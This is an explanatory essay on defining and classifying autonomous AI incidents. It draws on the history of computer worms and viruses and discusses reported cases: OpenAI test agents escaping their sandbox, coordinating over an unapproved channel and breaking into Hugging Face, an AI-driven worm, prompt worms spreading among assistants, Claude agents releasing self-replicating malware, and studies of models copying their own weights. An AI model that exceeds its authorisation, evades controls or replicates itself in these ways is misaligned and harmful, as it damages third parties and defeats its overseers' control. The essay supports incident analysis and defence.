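# Defining and classifying autonomous AI incidents: worms, self-replication and the recognition of warning signs

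## What has to be decided when an AI agent causes an incident

An autonomous AI incident is an event in which an AI agent causes or nearly causes harm without a person choosing each step. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. When an agent breaks into other computers, copies itself or gets out of a test, somebody has to decide what kind of event it was. That decision affects whether people record the event, report it to a regulator or treat it as a warning. Much of the vocabulary, including "worm" and "incident", comes from computer security and was in use long before language models existed.

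Two events from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on how terms are defined. In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto had built and released on a sealed network of 33 machines. A worm is a program that runs by itself and spreads working copies of itself to other machines. This one was AI-driven, meaning that a language model worked out how to get into each new machine. On average, it copied itself to about 20 of the 33 machines in a week. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not report any copying of the models' weights, the files that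 make up the models.

People who agree on every fact about the Toronto worm and the Hugging Face intrusion could still disagree about which, if either, was the first AI worm incident, because the answer depends on how they define "worm" and "incident". If a worm must spread working copies and an incident must do harm outside an experiment, neither qualifies. Markus Limacher takes roughly this position in *AI Worms* (2026), on the blog of the security company InfoGuard. Limacher counts no AI worm outside a laboratory, and excludes the Hugging Face intrusion because nothing replicated across networks. If "incident" includes experiments, the first was the Toronto worm. If "worm" includes any AI that moves from machine to machine without anyone directing it, the first was the Hugging Face intrusion.

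### What it means to copy an agent

An agent has two main parts, the weights and the scaffold. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the AI model, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The scaffold is the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Companies often test agents in a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that executes the model's actions. The weights normally sit on other machines, so an agent can get out of its sandbox and do a good deal of damage while the weights stay where they are.

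Copied weights alone are a file, which does nothing until somebody runs it. A scaffold copied without weights has no model inside, but it can still act if it can reach a model over the network. The Toronto worm relied on this. It installed the model on captured machines that had a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. On weaker machines it left a copy of the agent software, which sent its requests to a captured GPU machine. Model self-replication, in the strict sense, means that an agent places its own weights and scaffold on another machine and starts a working copy there. By that standard, only the worm's copies on GPU machines count, although every copy counts as a worm infection.

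Operators routinely copy sandboxes, for example to run the same test a thousand times, and may serve all the agents in them from the same model. A classifier therefore can't tell from these copies whether an agent replicated. Text can also spread between agents without any model being copied. A prompt worm is an instruction that makes an AI agent pass the same instruction on to other agents. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work on prompt worms in AI email assistants.

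### Events, incidents and the terms around them

Security teams start with a very broad category, the event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An agent downloading a software package is an event, and a large test produces huge numbers of them. A cybersecurity incident, under a definition taken from US law, is an occurrence that "without lawful authority" actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also qualifies. The Hugging Face intrusion easily meets this definition, and would have met it even if the agents had taken no data.

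Definitions of an *AI* incident often require actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes actual harms from potential dangers in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An agent that breaks its developer's security rules without causing any of these harms has therefore caused a cybersecurity incident under the American definition, but not an AI incident under the OECD's.

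The OECD calls such cases "AI hazards", events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", in the wording reprinted by the blog beSpacific. A fair example occurred in late May 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training first reached the internet against the rules of its environment, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a safeguard worked. For example, an agent might try to send its weights to an outside server and fail because a firewall blocks the connection. Depending on the definition used, a collection of cases would record this as an incident, as a hazard or not at all. The AI Incident Database, which is public, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*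 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise divides incidents into harm events and near misses, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, and it can exist in software for years without anything happening. The service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages had such flaws before any agent found them. In one example of an incident from Nelson and colleagues, an attacker identifies a new vulnerability and then exploits it to gain unauthorised access; it is the exploitation that jeopardises someone's system.

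A demonstration is an event that researchers stage to show that something is possible, as the Toronto team did with its worm. Security people describe an event as "in the wild" when it happens on real systems outside a controlled experiment.

### Six questions, in order

Whoever classifies an event, whether a company's security team, a database editor or a regulator, has to answer six questions. It helps to take them in this order, because later answers depend on earlier ones.

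1. Did something replicate? The classifier has to establish what the agent copied and whether the copy ran. This comes first because it determines what it would take to end the event. An operator can switch off an agent that runs in one place. The Toronto worm spread its reasoning across captured machines, which left "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation", as Guan and colleagues put it.

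2. Who made the decisions? People decided that there would be a Toronto worm, and the model decided how to enter each machine. In July, people set the agents a hacking test, and the agents picked the outside targets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats worms that humans release deliberately and agents that replicate on their own initiative as separate threats, with extra barriers in the way of the second. Rogue replication is the far end of the scale: model self-replication outside human control, sustained by resources that the copies obtain themselves.

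3. Was it authorised, and by whom? OpenAI had given its agents permission to attack software inside the test. It had not given them permission to attack Hugging Face, and it had no right to. The operator of the agent and the owner of the machine are often different parties, and a classifier needs an answer for each. Agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission form a rogue deployment, whether or not they copy themselves.

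4. Where did it happen? The main possibilities are a sealed laboratory network, the developer's own infrastructure and somebody else's systems. One event can pass through several. The July intrusion began inside an evaluation and ended on another company's production servers, so "it was only a test" is true of its beginning and false of its end.

5. How good is the evidence? A strong case for one claim can be a weak case for another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates the Toronto experiments as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, since the researchers avoided optimising for stealth and used a deliberately vulnerable network. For the July intrusion there is OpenAI's account and an outside investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Virtually all the data that the investigators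 analysed came from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. What the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July therefore rests mainly on the company's word.

6. How severe was it? Damage done and danger revealed can come far apart. The Toronto worm damaged nothing that anyone relied on, and a grade based on realised harm would put it at zero. A grade based on what the same design could do on an ordinary company network would not. Severity comes last because an alarming first impression can easily colour the other five answers.

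### Two kinds of error

One possible error is to classify a non-event as an outbreak. A security team might read that an AI worm took over 62 percent of a network, miss that the network was sealed and built with known weaknesses, and take its own systems offline. This error burdens the people who respond and stops other people's work, and these effects accumulate. Sidhu and colleagues point out that high volumes of alerts force human operators to keep triaging and validating them, and they expect balancing sensitivity against this burden to get harder as AI systems grow.

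A classifier can also file a real precursor as routine, missing a smaller event that shows part of the behaviour seen in a later, serious one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert at OpenAI on 27 June. Staff investigated and found that agents had set up a message board of their own and were using it to help them move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. The security team opened an incident, closed a known route, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in any of these decisions, and some fell on a customer of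 Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

A team may ignore a warning sign without being careless, because most of the harm from missing it can fall on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed precursor does 50. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 percent. But if 45 of the 50 units fall on other companies and the team on call counts only its own 5, its threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. The team would therefore ignore an alert with a 10 percent chance of being real, which is the right decision if only the harm to itself counts.

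OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts counteracts this bias. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This will mean more needless pauses for OpenAI's own researchers. Outside the companies, less counteracts the bias. Mature high-risk industries watch for near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A false alarm is usually obvious within days, but a precursor filed as routine may never come to light unless a disaster follows.

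### Two senses of "warning shot"

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot", a term AI safety writers have used since 2019 and still use in different ways. In the broad sense, it means any AI-caused event that inspires concern. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of a system that tries to break out of its safeguards and is caught before it does any harm, which is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

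In the narrow sense, the event reveals a way that something catastrophic could happen. OpenAI's use is close to this, since the company presented the intrusion as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Some writers define the narrow sense by damage instead. AISafety.info requires disastrous consequences such as mass death, and the *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. The entry suggests "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, but notes that people use the two terms as synonyms.

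A damage test based on deaths would exclude the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, even though it is a well-known warning. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the meltdown as highly relevant to the dangers of nuclear power but rates the harm it caused as too small to measure. The test of what an event reveals is more useful for classifying events, because people can apply it before anyone has died.

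The broad sense has its own weakness because it depends on the audience. The essayist Gwern, in a passage quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls the usual definition "viciously circular" because people promise to believe in a risk once they see an event that convinces them of it. An event also has to reach people before it can alarm them. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes this explicit by requiring a public display of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what an AI system's makers intended. The 27 June alert showed agents using an unapproved channel to move through a network, but only OpenAI's staff saw it, and they let the evaluation run.

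## How computer viruses and worms were defined and named

Computer scientists were using "worm" and "virus" as technical terms by the mid-1980s, but their definitions differed on what a program had to copy, where the copy had to go and whether harm mattered. When a program spread across the Internet in November 1988, some specialists who analyzed its code called it a worm and others called it a virus.

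### Worms at Xerox

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program running in a computer network. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, borrowed the idea for experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network and many were idle at night. They defined a worm as "a computation which lives on one or more machines" and called the part on each machine a segment. In the simplest design, each segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy, and the segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and loaded the program onto it to restore the number.

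These worms did not attack machines. A segment checked whether a machine was idle and, if it was, sent it a request to restart with a program that the segment supplied. The worms had no code for writing to the local disk, so users could leave their disks in place. Shoch and Hupp used worms to show a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, place wake-up calls and test network connections among up to 120 machines.

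One small worm still got out of control. The researchers left it running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted while being sent between machines. They stopped the worm with an emergency signal they had built in to shut down every worm, but 100 machines around the building were left out of operation.

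In this early usage, "worm" meant all the copies together, so a program running on 20 machines was one worm with 20 segments. Later writers treated each copy as a complete worm. The difference affects how infections are counted and what a defender has to do, since the Xerox worms depended on communication between their segments and separate copies do not.

### Cohen's virus, and why no program can detect every virus

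Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". According to WeLiveSecurity's *Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term* (2017), Len Adleman, Cohen's supervisor at the University of Southern California, came up with the name while he was also researching HIV in a molecular biology laboratory. Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours in November 1983. In each of five trials on a shared Unix computer, it gave the attacker full rights over the system, taking under 30 minutes on average. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

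Under Cohen's definition, a virus must infect other programs, changing them so that they carry the virus too. Cohen therefore excluded programs that only travel through networks, such as the Xerox worm. A program doesn't have to cause harm to count as a virus. Cohen described a useful one that would ask the user's permission, compress a program to save disk space and attach itself to that program to unpack it later. The definition also covers some things people wouldn't ordinarily call a virus. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, qualifies if it compiles a new version of itself.

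Cohen also proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Call it D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a new program, C, that contains a copy of D and begins by running D on C itself.
3. Build C so that it does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
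4. Suppose D answers "virus". Then C never infects anything, so C is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D answers "not a virus". Then C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong again.
6. D has no other answer to give. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

A perfect detector D must return D(C) = "virus" exactly when the program C infects. But C is built to infect exactly when D(C) = "not a virus", so D cannot be perfect.

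Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake on any program. It still allows a detector for a particular virus. Cohen gave the example of a sample virus that marked each infected file with "1234567" in the first line, so a check for that line finds the virus. An attacker can defeat the check by changing the marker, and the defender can then write a new check. The proof also allows a general detector that makes some errors, and Cohen thought those errors might be worth accepting in order to catch a large number of viruses.

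The proof is also about predicting what a program will do. Someone classifying an incident usually has the easier task of finding out whether a program has already copied itself, and logs can often show this. The proof matters more when a test finds no copying, because the program may still copy itself under conditions that the test did not create.

### The dispute over the Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began to spread through the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it. The program broke into two makes of computer running versions of Unix, copied itself and attacked further machines, reaching thousands. A faulty check allowed it to infect the same machine repeatedly, and copies piled up until some machines could do nothing but run them.

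Newspapers called the 1988 program a virus. Eugene Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, argued for "worm" and gave definitions that many later writers adopted. A worm can run independently and can send "a fully working version of itself" to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when somebody runs one of those programs. By these definitions the 1988 program was a worm, because it ran by itself and altered no other program. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, gave almost the same definitions and also chose "worm". Reynolds attributed the popularity of "virus" partly to some computer people who had decided the program was a virus before anyone had taken a copy apart.

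At MIT, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, called it a virus. They went back to biology, where a virus reproduces inside a host cell, and asked what part of a computer system corresponds to the host. They considered several candidates:

- If the host is the network, the comparison fails, because the program attacked particular computers and not the network itself.
- If the host is a computer, "virus" looks promising, although some people would say "worm" because the host survived. Eichin and Rochlis replied that not all biological viruses destroy their host cells.
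- If the host is a stored program, as in Cohen's definition, "virus" is wrong, because the program modified none.
- If the host is a process, meaning a program that is currently running, "virus" fits. The intruder entered through a running network service and tricked it into starting a new process, which then tried to reproduce.

They chose the last. They also objected to "worm" because biological worms have connected segments and the 1988 program had none, though the Xerox worms did.

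Spafford replied that the MIT argument required people to see the whole Internet as the infected host, but Eichin and Rochlis had considered the network as host in their published paper and rejected it. His better objection was that terms for computer professionals should be easy for them to apply, and a reader should not need to know the difference between two kinds of viral reproduction to name a program. "Host" also already had a meaning in computing other than "process". Spafford and Reynolds therefore had the more usable definition, although Eichin and Rochlis showed that "virus" and "worm" have no fixed meaning until somebody says what the host is.

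The choice of name made very little practical difference. Both sides had the same facts and recommended closing the same security holes. Responders urgently needed to know whether the program had altered files on the machines it entered. If it had, they would have to find and restore every altered file; otherwise they could kill the running copies, close the holes and carry on. They could not infer the answer from the word "worm". People feared the worst on the first night, but teams at Berkeley and MIT reconstructed the program's code and found that it destroyed no data and left nothing behind to go off later.

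Misunderstanding how the program spread did more harm than misnaming it. Many sites learned that it was spreading through their mail software and shut down their mail. Their machines were still exposed because the program had other ways in, and the shutdowns delayed messages about how to stop it, some by as much as twenty hours, as Eichin and Rochlis reported.

Whether the program was called a virus or a worm could have mattered in court. Reynolds mentions a bill before Congress called the Computer Virus Eradication Act of 1988. A law that prohibited only viruses, and defined them as programs that insert themselves into other programs, would not have covered Morris's program, which did not insert itself into any. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerned unauthorised access to computers, so the prosecution did not have to prove that his program was either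 a virus or a worm.

### Moving without copying, and copying without malice

Two programs from the 1970s are awkward for any definition, which makes them useful tests of what a definition needs.

Bob Thomas, at the engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper as a demonstration on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. According to Shoch and Hupp, Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer of the same type, transfer itself there with its files and resume running. It used one machine at a time, but Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes left copies behind. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

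The original Creeper moved from machine to machine without multiplying, so an operator who stopped it had stopped all of it. If every copy of a program makes one more each round, a single copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. A definition of "worm" that includes movement alone groups together two events that call for very different responses. It therefore makes sense to require that the number of working copies can grow, and to call Creeper's behaviour migration.

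Moving differs from replicating by only one step, however, because a computer moves a program by copying it and then stopping the original. If the second step fails, the program has replicated. Shoch and Hupp encountered a version of this problem. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable, and somebody temporarily disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment stops receiving reports from the other and recruits a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two worms of two segments each, although nobody programmed the worm to multiply in this way. A classifier who sees a program arrive on a new machine therefore has to check whether it is still running on the old one.

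ANIMAL is a test case for whether malice belongs in the definition of a virus. John Walker wrote the guessing game in 1974 for a large UNIVAC computer, and so many other sites asked for it that he grew tired of mailing tapes. According to his account, *The Animal Episode*, he solved this in January 1975 by adding a routine called PERVADE to the game. While someone played, PERVADE checked every directory the player could write to and put an up-to-date copy of the game in each. When a user with special privileges played, the game copied itself into the system library, where everyone could get it. It spread to other sites on tapes that users exchanged. About a week after its release in San Francisco, it was established on a machine near Washington.

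PERVADE exploited no flaw and was carefully written never to overwrite an unrelated file. Managers found it funny. It died out in 1976 because a new operating system changed the tables that PERVADE read, so it could no longer find anywhere to copy itself.

A definition that required malice would exclude ANIMAL. The game nonetheless spread without the knowledge of the people who spread it, and Walker used it to warn site managers about what a less friendly author could do by the same method. Walker later called it the first computer virus, but it doesn't strictly meet Cohen's definition, because PERVADE copied the whole game into directories and didn't modify other programs. It also isn't clearly a worm in Spafford's sense, because people carried the tapes from one machine to the next.

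Like ANIMAL, the 1988 Morris program supports leaving intent out of the definition. Some people wanted to call it a virus because it was destructive and, after the Xerox experiments, they thought of worms as harmless. Spafford answered that intent and effect are sometimes hard to judge and that people define them differently. More than a year after the event, Reynolds reported that the community still disagreed about whether the program had escaped during testing or its author had released it on purpose to expose security flaws. If the name had depended on motive, nobody could have named the program while it was spreading.

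A definition based only on mechanism covers Cohen's self-compiling compiler and the permission-seeking compression virus as well as real attacks, and a security team can't respond to all of them in the same way. Recording permission and intent separately from mechanism solves this problem, and lets investigators leave those entries blank or revise them later without renaming the program.

### Classifying worms on five axes

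*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) replaced the single label with a description on five separate axes. By then there were many worms to compare, and responders had learned that defences against one kind did little against another. The table lists the five axes and places the Morris worm on each.

| Axis | What it describes | The Morris worm |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | How the worm finds machines to attack | Mainly from lists of other machines stored on the infected one |
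| Carrier | How the worm's code reaches the target | By a second channel: a small starter program connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the rest |
| Activation | What sets the code running | Self-activation: it exploited services that were already running and needed no help from a user |
| Payload | What the worm does besides spread | Nothing |
| Attacker and motive | Who would release it, and why | Experimental curiosity |

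Weaver and colleagues supply the entries for target discovery, payload and motive. The entries for carrier and activation follow from Spafford's account of the 99-line starter program. The motive is the least certain entry, because Reynolds recorded disagreement about it. The entry for target discovery may be incomplete, because Eichin and Rochlis thought the worm may also have tried guessed addresses on nearby networks. The taxonomy allows a worm to use several methods on the same axis.

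A worm can cause a severe incident even if its payload is empty. The Morris worm carried no instructions to delete or steal anything, but the load its copies put on machines was enough to disrupt the Internet for days.

Classifying worms by how they are activated changes the old boundary between worms and viruses. A worm may start by itself, or it may be started by a scheduled task such as an automatic update, by something a user does anyway, such as logging in, or by a person who has been persuaded to run it. Melissa (1999) and ILoveYou (2000) spread by email and relied on recipients to open an attachment. Weaver and colleagues count both as worms and treat human activation as the slowest kind.

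This is hard to reconcile with the start of the same paper, which separates viruses from worms on the ground that viruses need some user action to spread, though it describes the line as "not all that sharp". Melissa was code inside a Word document, which makes it a virus by most definitions, but it also sent itself across networks by email, so nearly everyone who had to deal with it considered it an email worm. The five axes are an improvement because two people who disagree about the label can still write down the same five entries. They also separate whether a program spread from how much a person helped. Someone who clicks on an attachment helps the worm spread but does not choose its next victims.

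### Who decides that two infections are the same

Defenders also needed names for particular viruses, but for most of the field's history they had no agreed ones. Vesselin Bontchev, an anti-virus researcher, tells of a user whose virus scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought her machine had five viruses. When she removed one with one product and the other products stopped reporting the rest, she concluded that the others had noticed and gone into hiding.

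Early researchers named viruses after the places where they turned up, such as Jerusalem and Vienna. This stopped working once a virus could appear in several countries within hours. CARO, an informal group of anti-virus researchers, devised what became the most widely used naming scheme. A name such as Win32/MyDoom.BQ gives the platform (Win32), the family (MyDoom) and the variant (BQ). CARO groups programs into families by how similar their code is.

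According to Bontchev, who documented the scheme, confusion persisted partly because the rules covered how to construct a name but not which name a given program should have. Two companies could follow the rules and still give the same new program different names, such as MyDoom.BQ and MyDoom.ED. Choosing the right name meant comparing the program with every known relative. Bontchev estimated that there were nearly 250,000 known malicious programs, and in many months more than 5,000 new ones appeared. Attackers also compressed their programs with different tools, which made copies of the same program look different from outside. The people with the skill to maintain a neutral reference collection already worked for competing companies. Once a company had used a name in a press release, changing it was also expensive.

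Cohen proved that no procedure can always decide whether two evolved forms of a virus are equivalent, so the obstacles are theoretical as well as practical. The proof resembles the one about detection. Suppose two versions of a virus each run such a procedure on the pair. If it returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they are different. If it returns "different", neither prints anything and they behave identically. In practice, analysts match most samples well enough, but they rely on judgement and on tools that sometimes fail.

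The American government tried to address the problem by giving each threat a single, neutral number. *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (Kuo and Beck, 2005) announced the scheme, which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, ran under US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. Vendors could keep their own names and use the number to show that they meant the same threat. This helped in some cases. For example, CME-711 was a program that the press called the Storm worm, and MITRE's news page quoted an article that listed it as Peacoan, Fudip, Tibs and Zhelatin in four companies' products.

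The scheme did not last. Before its launch, anti-virus experts had told eWeek (2005) that a voluntary programme would struggle to respond quickly to fast outbreaks. By May 2008, Seltzer (2008), in *CME RIP*, described the project as decrepit and contrasted it with MITRE's CVE identifiers for software vulnerabilities, which nearly everyone used. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)* page instead attributes the scheme's end to the public having less need of common names as attackers moved, from late 2006 onwards, from widespread outbreaks to localised and targeted ones.

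These explanations are compatible. A shared number is most useful when many people encounter the same program at once, and becomes less useful and harder to assign when attackers produce thousands of variants and each victim sees a different one. But MITRE's explanation omits the difficulty Bontchev describes, which existed before 2006 and would have remained even if the big outbreaks had continued.

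The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in 1993 to separate viruses that were really spreading from the many in anti-virus companies' collections that had never infected an ordinary user. Volunteer reporters in different countries, mostly anti-virus professionals, sent in what they had found. A virus went on the main list once at least two reporters had seen it, and on a supplementary list if only one had. The rule was simple to apply and protected the main list against one person's mistake, but the main list could leave out a program written for one victim, which might do great damage and never reach a second reporter.

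### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this applies to AI agents with little change. Investigators may find an agent's intent harder to establish than Morris's, which strengthens Spafford's reason for keeping intent out of the name. If an agent copies its weights to a new server and the original then stops, it has done what Creeper did. Whoever classifies the event should check how many copies are still running before deciding whether it was replication. An agent that spreads as a worm is still a worm if a person approves one of the steps, just as ILoveYou was still a worm even though people opened it.

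The WildList's rule needs more adaptation because only a few organisations may see any trace of an incident involving an AI agent. A second report is then more likely to come from another party to the same event, such as a developer whose logs agree with the victim's, than from another victim.

Two assumptions in the five-axis taxonomy are also weaker than they were. Weaver and colleagues included motive because "worms are ultimately written by humans". But an agent may attack a target that no human chose, and then the motive of whoever built or launched it explains only part of what happened. They also assumed that a worm's author had chosen its method, or several methods, in advance. That does not hold for an AI-driven worm, so whoever classifies it may have to record target discovery, carrier and activation separately for every infection.

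The assumption that copies share recognisable code fails outright. CARO's families depend on it, as does any scanner that looks for a known sequence. An agent can write different attack code for each machine and could rewrite its own scaffold in another programming language as it spreads. A prompt worm can pass on its instruction in different words. Investigators who compared only the files might then mistake one worm for several unrelated programs.

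Investigators could also mistake an ordinary download for self-replication. Many AI models are available for anyone to download, and every download of a given model has identical weights. If investigators find the same model on machines A and B, an agent on A may have copied itself to B, or B's owner may have downloaded the model earlier for an ordinary purpose. The files would match in both cases. Finding a conventional worm's code on a machine was good evidence that the worm had been there, because hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to keep a copy.

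Cohen's and Spafford's definitions still apply. Cohen's phrase "possibly evolved copy" allows for copies that differ from the original, and Spafford's requirement of a fully working version concerns what the copy can do rather than what it looks like. But instead of matching files, a classifier now needs evidence of descent, such as logs showing that a process on A sent the scaffold and weights to B and started them there. Without those logs, investigators may know exactly what is running on B and still be unable to say whether it is a copy of the agent on A.

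## Testing whether an AI system replicated itself

Logs that link two machines don't establish what was transferred between them or what the copy can do. People use "replicated" for anything from a copied file to a growing population of running agents, so when classifying an incident it is more useful to ask four narrower questions, each with its own evidence.

1. What did the agent copy? It may have copied weights, scaffold, prompt text, credentials (passwords and access keys) or a control script, which is an ordinary program that carries out instructions on the new machine. An image of the machine's disk and a record of network traffic usually settle this. Weights are hard to miss, since those of a capable model can take up more than 100 GB.
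2. Does the copy run without the original? Investigators can disconnect the original, send the copy a request and see whether it answers. They also have to find out where the copy gets its model output. A scaffold that sends every request back to the first machine will look alive until somebody unplugs that machine.
3. Does the copy make a further copy? The evidence is a record of two links in a row: A started B, and then B, without help from A, started C.
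4. Does it obtain its own computing resources? Investigators need to know who supplied the machine, the login and the money. An agent that installs itself on a server its operator had reserved for it has not obtained anything.

The agent's own logs are weak evidence on all four points. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack or copy, so Guan and colleagues checked its logs against separate programs that probed each host for running processes and other traces. They reported only the results on which the logs and the probes agreed.

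### Self-copying code with no model in it

The first question excludes some events that sound like AI replication. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers gave them competing instructions for rewriting a shared program in another programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. A copy of the malware is not a copy of Claude, so a classifier should record a self-copying program and, separately, that an AI agent released it.

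The Shai-Hulud worm spread outside the laboratory in September 2025 through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm collected the developer's credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Shai-Hulud counts as a worm, though a conventional one, because its copies ran without the original and made further copies.

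AI seems to have played only a small part in the worm attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that the author had used a language model to write one of the scripts, based on its comments and emoji. If so, a model helped to create the worm, but the worm spread using fixed code. An attack on the Nx software packages a few weeks earlier used AI more. Its code directed AI coding tools that victims had already installed to search for valuable files, but, like the worm, it did not copy a model.

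### Prompt worms copy only text

Prompt worms need a separate category because every infection involves an AI model but doesn't copy it. The first well-known example was Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in 2024 and named after the 1988 Morris worm. It was text that spread among AI email assistants that draft replies by looking up old messages. An assistant could retrieve the text, follow its instructions and include it in the next email. The recipient's assistant would then store the text and might do the same. ClawWorm, described in 2026, spreads similarly among agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. It also writes itself into an agent's configuration so that it survives a restart.

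The answers to the four questions are unusual for a prompt worm. The agent copies only text. That text can outlast its original but does nothing until an agent reads it, so it is closer to Spafford's virus than to his worm. The prompt worm does make further copies. It needs no computing resources of its own, because the victim is already running a model and paying for it. Guan and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt worms, in which the language model is mainly the environment or the target, from their own worm, in which the model carries out the attack.

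If all the assistants infected by a prompt worm use one company's model, that company can stop the worm everywhere by blocking its text or suspending the service, but nobody can do that to copied weights running on a stranger's machine. Investigators looking for a prompt worm have to search messages and agent memory for an instruction that reappears, possibly reworded, in what a second agent sends to a third. They won't find large file transfers or unexplained GPU use, which are the usual signs of copied weights.

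### A copy that runs by itself

A group at Fudan University was the first to report that language models could copy themselves from start to finish. The group's paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two models. It counted a replication as successful if the copy was separate from the original, had the same functionality and kept running.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 models into the same scaffold and gave each one ten trials. They mainly chose models with downloadable weights, because a copied scaffold that depends on a company's server stops when the company turns it off. They instructed the agent to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it the login details for requesting a target machine. The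 agent then had to transfer its weights and scaffold, install what was missing, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if both programs were running on the target and the new agent answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in at least one of their ten trials. The best two each succeeded in seven, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. The true number of capable systems may have been higher than 11, because a model with a one in ten chance of success will fail all ten trials about 35 percent of the time.

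Most objections to the setup concern the help the researchers gave the agent. They told it to replicate, provided a login and had a machine ready for it, so the experiment could not show an agent escaping confinement or obtaining resources. The "other machine" was also a container, an isolated environment, on the same physical server. The copy had its own model and scaffold and would have kept running if the original program had ended, but not if the server had lost power. A greeting from the copy shows that it responds, but not that it has the "same functionality" required by the group's definition.

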